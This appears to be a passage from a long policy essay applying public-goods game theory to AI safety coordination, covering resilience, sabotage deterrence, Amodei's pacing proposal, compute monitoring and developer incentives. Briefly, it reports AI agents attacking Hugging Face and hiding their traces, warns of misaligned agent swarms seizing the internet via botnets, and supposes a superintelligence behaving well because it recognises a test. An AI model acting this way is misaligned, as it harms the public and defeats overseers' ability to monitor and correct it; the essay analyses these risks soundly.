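VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time.

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a publicly available model and a new scanning tool. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses fixing software they controlled, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Money may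 help with open-source repairs, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

One developer supplied a great deal of discovery for everyone, as the best-shot view predicts, but it could not supply the repairs. Anthropic also expected the advantage to be temporary, because many other companies would soon develop equally capable models.

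### Building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on every model being well behaved or on keeping models away from dangerous people. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected part today.

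Kapoor and Narayanan set out the historical case in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In the early years of the internet, self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded by strengthening its defenses rather than restricting computers. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, installed patches sooner and paid people who reported flaws.

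Fuzzers, testing tools that feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, are a useful precedent. For years they have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could download them as freely as defenders, but defenders gained more, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which currently cannot defend themselves well.

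They accept that the balance between attack and defence could change. A hospital needs time to buy a new tool, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can skip those steps. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance in cybersecurity. They weren't certain, but thought the evidence was strong enough to justify urgent action.

Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what a rogue AI could do. They deny that an uncontrolled AI is catastrophic in itself. They would identify the specific ways it could cause harm, such as hacking or making biological weapons, and build defences against each. This is sensible if the list is nearly complete. But a superintelligence might find a way that nobody had listed, and the experience with fuzzers gives little evidence about that possibility.

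Good defences could greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example of one careless developer and four careful ones, the total risk was about 33%, with a 60% chance that a misaligned system would overpower everyone. If better defences cut that 60% to 10% for every developer, the total would fall to about 5.6%, whereas halving the careless developer's own risk lowered the total only to about 18%. Even with a 20% chance that the defences would be useless, the total would be about 11%, a third of the original figure.

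### One gap or several barriers

The calculation treats defences as one thing that someone can build for everybody, but usually they are not. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges that resilience needs action from many more parties than restrictions on AI companies would. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of organisations have to act on the warnings they receive. One careful actor may design an excellent defence, but an attacker can look for a place where nobody has installed it. The main reply to the best-shot view is therefore that defences can have a weakest link too.

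How serious this is depends on what an attacker needs. If a thousand organisations each have a 99% chance of having closed some dangerous gap, and those chances are independent, the chance that all of them have closed it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An attacker who tries them all will almost certainly get in somewhere. The other 999 are still safe if the damage stays inside one small business, but they may not be if that business supplies their software.

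A biological attack is different because the attacker has to succeed at several steps, which take materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. If four barriers each independently stop 70% of attempts, about 0.8% (0.3⁴) get past all four. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is one such barrier. A single supplier that ships without checking could remove it for everyone who knows where to order, and 2.7% of attempts would then get past the other three. Checking is a weakest-link good among suppliers, but the other barriers limit the harm that one careless supplier can cause.

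AI could weaken this protection by making attempts more common. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56% when all four barriers work and about 94% when one is missing. One careful actor can help most where it controls a barrier that every attacker must cross, and least where it must persuade thousands of others to close the same gap.

### Stopping others by sabotage

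A state that doubts all these defences could try to stop dangerous systems from being built. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading powers can already do this to one another. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state that races for superintelligence to dominate the others. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because everyone is in danger if the state loses control of the system, and the rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme, attack the data centres. A state that expects this will not race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

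If the threat of attack on data centres works, restraint no longer depends on the least willing party, because one capable rival is enough to stop a project. But the strongest state also needs a rival that can stop it, so this isn't protection by a single benevolent power. The threat also doesn't work against terrorists, who may have no data centre to attack. To guard against them, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, protecting trained models from theft and building safeguards into AI services, all of which need many governments and companies to do their part.

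Deterrence also becomes harder as the prize grows. Suppose a state values success at 100 and would lose 30 if its rivals wrecked the project. On average, it gains by trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 100/130, or about 77%. If success is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to about 97%. Superintelligence would be a very large prize, particularly for a government that believed it could keep control of it.

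The sabotage also has to come in time. A country can threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it may be too late to sabotage a rival that already has a working superintelligence. Sabotage requires rivals to see one another's AI infrastructure clearly, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the time a state would need to build a secret data centre as a crucial unknown. Better security protects a model from theft, but it may also keep rivals from seeing what a project is doing.

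Escalation is an obvious danger, because a government whose data centres are attacked may see more at stake than its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open them to some outside scrutiny. These measures would make an attack less deadly and less surprising, but the victim would still have to choose not to retaliate.

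Mistakes are likely as well. Suppose one of a hundred large data centres hides a forbidden project, and intelligence services detect such a project 90% of the time but raise a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms would be genuine. Governments would investigate further before attacking, but they might have little time. The unilateralist's curse applies too, since any of several states could attack alone.

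The remaining objection is that a state strong enough to stop everyone else's projects, and safe from interference with its own, could use AI to rule as it liked. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could support an unshakable totalitarian regime, and they see mutual sabotage partly as a way to avoid this outcome. The more completely one actor can enforce safety, the more everyone else has to trust it, so other states have reason to resist before it gains that much control.

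### Evidence that would decide between the views

A useful measure of whether defenders are winning would compare how long attackers need to exploit a flaw, once they have a capable model, with how long most users take to install the fix. Counts of discovered flaws are much less informative. Who suffers the damage also matters. If organisations that patch slowly suffer nearly all of it, well-defended organisations can protect themselves. Cybersecurity is closer to a weakest-link good if attackers regularly use the slow organisations to reach well-defended ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to attacking and defending teams on a simulated network and varying how many machines go unpatched.

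The useful measure for shared safety methods is how long the slowest frontier developer takes to adopt a technique that slows its work or costs it money, because quick adoption of easy techniques would prove little. To test deterrence, governments could hide a test facility and see how often another country's intelligence service finds it, though few would want to publish the result.

Loss of control is harder to study. Experimenters can assign a weaker, trusted AI to watch a stronger one and widen the gap in ability between them. Evidence that the weaker system still catches misbehaviour as the gap grows would support containment, while a collapse in its success rate would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Kapoor and Narayanan take some encouragement from the incidents of 2026, because the agents hid their traces badly and came to public attention when they were still far from causing serious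 harm. Agents that hid better would weaken that argument. Even a long run of successful tests would cover only systems that people could already build, and a superintelligence might behave well because it recognised the test.

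## The case that only the leading developers need to agree

Most careless AI developers could not cause a catastrophe, because they lack the chips, money or staff to build a system capable of one. On this view, an agreement can ignore them for now and needs to cover only the few developers that could build such a system soon, nearly all of which are in the United States and China.

The argument still uses the weakest-link rule but applies it only to developers able to build dangerous AI. Take again the five developers whose safety efforts score 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. If the fifth is two years away from being able to build anything dangerous, its carelessness does no harm until then, and the world's protection is 9. When it catches up, protection drops to 2. How long the argument holds therefore depends largely on how soon the other developers catch up.

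The list of leading developers is certainly short today. Chatham House, a British research institute, put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment to reach $98 billion in 2025. Together the two countries outspend the rest of the world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has projected that each training run for future frontier models could require $100 billion, which very few organisations could afford.

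### The proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out the best-known plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

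Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the developer was keeping its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes do something similar by placing supervisors inside a bank. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China.

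*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible terms by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

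In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He instead proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

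Many people in the industry had asked for something similar before Amodei's essay. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. After Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support too, according to Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two firms choosing whether to pace development.

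### Who gains from a slower race

Fudenberg and Koh also cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. Audits and resident evaluators take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, and a limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep companies in their present order, with Anthropic near the front.

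In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The danger may be real even if the company proposing limits would benefit from them. That self-interest is still a good reason to have somebody else set the limits and apply them only above a high level of capability. Such a threshold would spare small companies most of the cost, though it would still stop them from overtaking the leaders.

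The newsletter The AI Daily Brief collected complaints about the July letter, including that the industry wanted the government to stop work that the companies could theoretically stop themselves. The usual answer, which Axios gave in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. But a leader can take some steps alone, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

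The same article quoted the Treasury's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The objection is about which developers need to agree. If Chinese developers are close behind, a slowdown that leaves them out may achieve little.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The title is misleading, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

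In December, the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

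OpenAI and Anthropic have joined both arrangements, Google and Meta have joined only the American one, and the Chinese government has joined neither. The six companies in the accord do much of the frontier AI development in the United States, and Nvidia could help with monitoring because it designs most AI chips. But the commitments with set dates are about checking what companies do, and they don't limit how fast companies advance. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised nothing under the accord.

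Chatham House doubts that China and the United States will agree on enforceable limits soon. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. Since that assessment, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

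### What the leaders would limit

Developers who agree to slow down must also agree on what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so better models have a lower loss. Each laboratory would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

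Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal ability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

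A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI research is done by AI. It has begun to publish some figures of this kind, including how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Embedded evaluators could check such figures at a handful of companies, but nobody could check them at a company that refuses to let evaluators in.

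### A lead limits the delay

The leaders can delay their progress only by the length of their lead before someone outside the agreement catches up. Suppose the best outsider is six months behind and keeps going at its present speed. If the leaders stop, the outsider catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in a year, when they have made six months' worth of progress and are six months behind where they would otherwise have been. At 80% of full speed, the lead lasts thirty months, and the delay is again six months.

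If the lead is L months and the leaders slow to a fraction s of their old speed, the outsider catches up after L/(1 − s) months, by which time the leaders have delayed the frontier by exactly L months. The delay is the same whether they use up their lead quickly or slowly.

Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. For an agreement among American companies to provide that time, they would need an equally long lead over China. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the best public American models. If Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly others would catch up, the second step of Amodei's plan would provide about six months. He would then need the third step, which would bring in China, to get his year or two.

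Public models may understate the lead, because companies keep some of their best systems to themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above the company's best public model. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

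Outsiders might also slow down when the leaders do, since they would have less to copy. If the outsider in the example fell to half its old speed, the leaders would gain a year by stopping completely, instead of six months. If they slowed to a quarter of their old speed, they would gain eighteen months, because the outsider would take two years to catch up and the leaders would make only six months' worth of progress in that time. Amodei's plan keeps American export controls on chips, which should slow Chinese developers. He says that the United States can take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead, but in this model that is true only if China slows at least as much.

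An open-weight release is more dangerous than a rival that catches up but keeps its model private, because the rival adds only one dangerous developer. Once a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough chips can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

### The price of catching up

The cost of training AI to any given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a sixth of the computation. Scher and colleagues used a slower, threefold rate. The choice of rate substantially changes the projected future cost of a training run that costs $1 billion today.

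| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $333 million | $167 million |
| After two years | $111 million | $28 million |
| After three years | $37 million | $4.6 million |

At $1 billion, only a few companies and governments could afford the run. At $28 million, thousands of companies could.

The table assumes that the price of computing stays constant. If it also fell by 30% a year, the two-year figure at the sixfold rate would be about $14 million. The table leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which may cost more than the final run. It also assumes that improvements help small runs as much as large ones, but many do not, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique saves almost nothing on a run of 10²⁰ operations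 but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Costs would then fall more slowly as the runs became smaller.

The sixfold rate may also be out of date. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. This does not show that efficiency is improving seven times faster, since larger training runs also lower the loss. Measures of ability did not speed up as much.

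The assumption that matters most is that outsiders will have the better algorithms. They might read about them, hire people who know them or steal them, but otherwise they would have to find their own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

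An outsider with as many researchers as a leader but a tenth of the computing power would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's rate. If the leader improved efficiency sixfold a year, the outsider working alone would improve it about 1.9-fold. After two years, the billion-dollar run would still cost the outsider about $280 million. Bringing the cost down to $28 million would take the outsider more than five and a half years in total.

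The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that keeping algorithms secret could prolong a lead considerably, and that limiting computing power for research could slow the leading companies themselves. Tadepalli's analysis supports such limits.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Outsiders can also learn from a leader's model without knowing how it works. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026).

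How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is uncertain. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Both governments have a stake in the answer, because a large role for distillation would support tighter restrictions, while a smaller one would leave more of the credit to Chinese engineers.

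Distillation should be most useful for catching up with a model that already exists. If the leaders paused but kept selling access to their best models, outsiders could use those models to close the gap, but would need other methods to move ahead. The danger is therefore greatest if the leaders pause just short of a dangerous level, because distillation would bring many others to the same point. Leaders could prevent this distillation by keeping their strongest models private, but they would lose the revenue from those models.

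### What chip records can reveal

Governments have a fair chance of spotting an outsider that needs tens of thousands of chips. Sales records show roughly where advanced chips went, and a large data centre needs a building and a lot of electricity. Governments are much less likely to spot an outsider that needs only a few hundred chips.

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, and with a sixfold fall in computation each year, a hidden cluster of Nvidia H100 chips could match such a run in these times:

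| | Operations needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 4 months | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 19 days | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 32 days | 11 months |

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find only the largest of these clusters. Today an outsider with access to Anthropic's methods would have to use that cluster and risk detection, or wait for years. In two years it could use the smallest of the three.

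The pseudonymous forum user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters can use them too, publishing the advances helps people whom the inspectors cannot see. But keeping the advances secret would make it harder for rivals in a pause to tell whether a leader was still making progress.

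In reply, Vladimir Nesov, another user, pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models and that the largest probably took more. The usefulness of monitoring depends on how much computation a dangerous system would need, which nobody knows. Claude models trained with 10²⁶ operations are already in public use and have not caused a catastrophe. If a dangerous system would need 10²⁸ today, the requirement would take about two and a half years to fall to 10²⁶ at the sixfold rate. Monitoring could be very useful during those years, provided governments used the time to find the outsiders and deal with them.

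Even at a known site, inspectors cannot tell from chip counts and power readings whether a company is training a new model, serving customers or running a copied model. They would need access to the work itself, which China has so far been unwilling to grant. They would also have to monitor rented computing power, and some of the customers might be AI agents, which a list of leading developers would not include. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, Axios reported.

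### Using the delay

A slowdown among the leaders postpones the danger for roughly as long as their lead lasts, which is months if only American companies take part and perhaps a couple of years if Chinese companies join them. The delay would be shorter if the leaders kept stockpiling chips, because they could then make up much of the lost time once the limits ended.

Amodei would spend the time mainly on alignment research. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers have much more to learn from them. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

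Outsiders will eventually build equally capable models, so the leaders' research would have to do more than make their own models safer. The leaders would need to produce safety methods cheap enough for a less careful company to adopt, and help hospitals, software maintainers and others prepare for companies that don't adopt them. Governments would have to negotiate with the closest outsiders early, while those outsiders still needed chips or model access that the leaders could offer in return.

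The leaders would also need to decide what to do if an outsider catches up before the research has succeeded. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would wait until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, however long it took. Anthropic has favoured more flexibility and, as Mengesha points out, has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. That would let a relatively careful company keep competing, but one careless newcomer could then lead every developer ahead of it to be less careful.

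## Whether self-interest leads developers to match each other's restraint

A company can have an incentive to lower its safeguards because a rival has none, but it may also have an incentive to hold back because its rivals do. A small game shows the difference.

Two developers each decide whether to contribute to safety, say by skipping a dangerous training run. Contributing costs 1. If both contribute, each gets a benefit of 2. If only one does, nobody gets anything, because safety here is a weakest-link good. One developer's payoff is therefore:

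| | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1 | −1 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Leaving aside choices made at random, this game has two equilibria, one in which both developers contribute and one in which neither does. A developer that free rides while the other contributes saves 1 but loses 2, so it ends up worse off. A developer that contributes alone is also worse off than if it hadn't contributed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each party prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will.

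In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Summation goods often work like this. Suppose each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives both developers 0.8, whether or not the other contributes. They get 0.6 each if both contribute, but either could get 0.8 by stopping. A promise to contribute is hard to believe, because the developer making it would gain by breaking it.

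### When free riding comes back

The assurance game depends on the strict weakest-link rule. With a weaker-link good, a lone contribution still adds something, so free riding can become attractive again. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler 2001) gives an example in which one contribution gives each of two countries a benefit of 3, two contributions give each a benefit of 4, and contributing costs 2. If its partner contributes, a country nets 2 by joining in but 3 by doing nothing. If its partner does nothing, the country nets 1 by contributing alone and 0 otherwise. In this game, called Chicken, one country ends up contributing, and each would prefer that the other do it.

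Independent risks make AI safety a weaker-link good, so AI developers can have an incentive to free ride too. Suppose each of two developers has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe unless it pays for precautions that remove its risk, and each values avoiding a catastrophe at 100. One developer's precautions raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 49% to 70% if the other takes none, and from 70% to 100% if the other also takes them. Whether the developers take precautions depends on the price.

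| Cost of precautions | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|
| Below 21 | Take them whatever the other does |
| 21 to 30 | Take them if the other does (assurance game) |
| 30 to 51 | Never take them, though both would gain if both did (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 51 | Never take them, and joint precautions would not be worth the price either |

The dilemma disappears if the danger is great enough. If carelessness by either developer made a catastrophe certain, precautions would be useless unless both took them, and each would match the other's precautions as long as they cost it less than 100. People who think as Yudkowsky and Soares do therefore have the least reason to free ride.

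### How sure each party has to be

In the strict weakest-link game with n developers, suppose one developer is deciding whether to contribute and each of the others contributes independently with probability q. A developer that contributes gives up 1 for certain and gets 2 only if all n − 1 others contribute, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Contributing is worthwhile when the expected benefit, 2qⁿ⁻¹, is at least 1, so qⁿ⁻¹ must be at least one half.

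| Number of developers | Lowest q at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

Ten developers could each be 90% reliable and still have no reason to contribute, because the chance that the other nine all contribute is only 39%. With larger stakes, they could be less reliable. If the benefit were 20 instead of 2, the ten developers would each need to be only about 72% reliable. It would also help if the others all based their decisions on the same public event, such as whether the United States and China have signed an agreement, because confidence in one may then be nearly as good as confidence in all. Experiments can show how much confidence people actually have in such games.

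Developers doubt each other's restraint partly because they don't know how much the others would give up by it. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) model parties that each choose how much to give, knowing their own cost of giving but only the probabilities of the others' costs. Each party multiplies the benefit of giving a little more by the probability that everyone else will give at least as much. Nearly every party gives less than it would if it knew the others would match it.

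The loss from not knowing one another's costs can be large. In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, costs range from 0 to 1, and a party whose effort cost nothing would want a full unit of the good. If the average cost is one sixth, two parties supply 0.67 units on average and five supply only 0.17. If the parties could first tell one another their exact costs, two would supply 0.71 and five would supply 0.50. They would have reason to tell the truth, because nobody wants less of the good than the party with the highest cost. Barbieri and Malueg find that vague messages work worse, because honesty is no longer an equilibrium if a party can say only whether its situation is generally favourable.

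### The party with the least to gain

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied computer systems that are only as reliable as their most careless contributor. Let vᵢ be what party i gains if the system works, cᵢ the cost of each unit of its effort xᵢ, and P the chance that the system works. Party i's payoff is

vᵢ × P(min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)) − cᵢxᵢ.

Each party has a limit beyond which more effort would not be worth the cost, even if everyone else matched it. Below that limit, it wants to match the others. Any common level of effort between zero and the lowest of these limits is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The party with the lowest benefit relative to cost has the lowest limit.

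Suppose that P is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the smallest effort. Each party then reaches its limit when the chance of failure falls to cᵢ/vᵢ. A careful developer with a gain of 100 and a cost of 10 would raise reliability to at most 90%, and a reluctant one with the same gain and a cost of 25 to at most 75%. Together they could settle at any level up to 75%, and the careful developer would waste any effort beyond that.

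Reliability falls as more parties with differing costs join. If everyone's gain is 100 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 50, the best equilibrium gives an average reliability of 67% for two parties, 58% for five and 55% for ten, because a bigger group is more likely to include a party with high costs. Varian found that when parties are identical, their best equilibrium is the level they would choose jointly, regardless of their number. But that level reflects only the parties' own gains. A catastrophe would also harm billions of people who make no decisions about AI development, so developers could match one another perfectly at a level far too low for everyone else.

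The careful developer in the example could pay the reluctant one to do more. Their combined payoff is highest at 82.5%. Moving there from 75% would raise the careful developer's payoff by 3.9 and lower the reluctant one's by 1.4, so a payment of 2 would leave both better off.

Moving one at a time also helps, provided each party can see the earlier moves. The first mover knows that the second will match it up to the second's own limit, so it has no reason to choose a lower level. The only equilibrium is then the best of the equilibria possible when they move simultaneously, which is 75% in the example. Moving in sequence does not help with summation goods, where the first mover may do nothing and leave the second to provide the good. Amodei made a first move of this kind when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators before asking others to accept them, and Altman soon matched it.

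### Why strict liability fails

Courts could raise the cap by making careless parties pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a party pays for the other's losses whenever the system fails, however careful that party was. Varian found that this can work for summation goods but not, in general, for weakest-link goods. A victim who expects full compensation has no reason to make any effort, but a weakest-link system depends on the victim's effort too. If each party had to compensate the other and their losses were equal, the payments would cancel out and leave the original incentives unchanged.

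A negligence rule avoids this. The court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls short of it has to pay. Suppose the standard is 82.5% reliability and the careful developer meets it. The reluctant developer's payoff is about 39 if it meets the standard too. If it stopped at 75%, it would owe the other's losses whenever the system failed, and its payoff would drop to about 15. Both could still fall short, but Varian thinks the legal standard gives them an obvious level to settle on.

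No court can collect damages after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth. For the worst AI risks, a standard of care would therefore have to be enforced through inspections and penalties before anything went wrong. Varian's reasoning still supports a common standard that each developer must meet. A developer that met the standard would face no penalty for another developer's carelessness, though a catastrophe caused by that carelessness could still ruin them both.

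### A prize for being first

In weakest-link games, no player gains from being the only one to defect, but an AI developer that builds while others hold back might gain a great deal.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) uses a simple model to show when this matters. Either of two sides can build superintelligence or refrain. If neither builds, both get 0. Otherwise the first system to arrive is either aligned or catastrophic, and it settles everyone's future. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, and let p be the chance that the system is catastrophic. A side that builds while the other refrains gets

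(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p,

which is better than 0 only if p is below 10%. If the other side builds, building is always the better reply, since it gives an even chance of winning. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and an assurance game above it. In general, the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the harm of a catastrophe. It is 50% if the two are equal in size and 1% if the catastrophe is 99 times as large.

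How bad it is to lose to the other side affects how much trust restraint requires, but not the threshold. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and losing worth −1, a side should refrain if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to refrain. If losing were worth −5, that figure would rise to 71%.

The post argues that restraint should be possible by Amodei's and Musk's own estimates of the risk, because both have put it at 10% or more and a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as victory is good. One commenter replied that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For that person W, the value of winning, is much larger, and the risk needed to justify restraint could be far above 10%.

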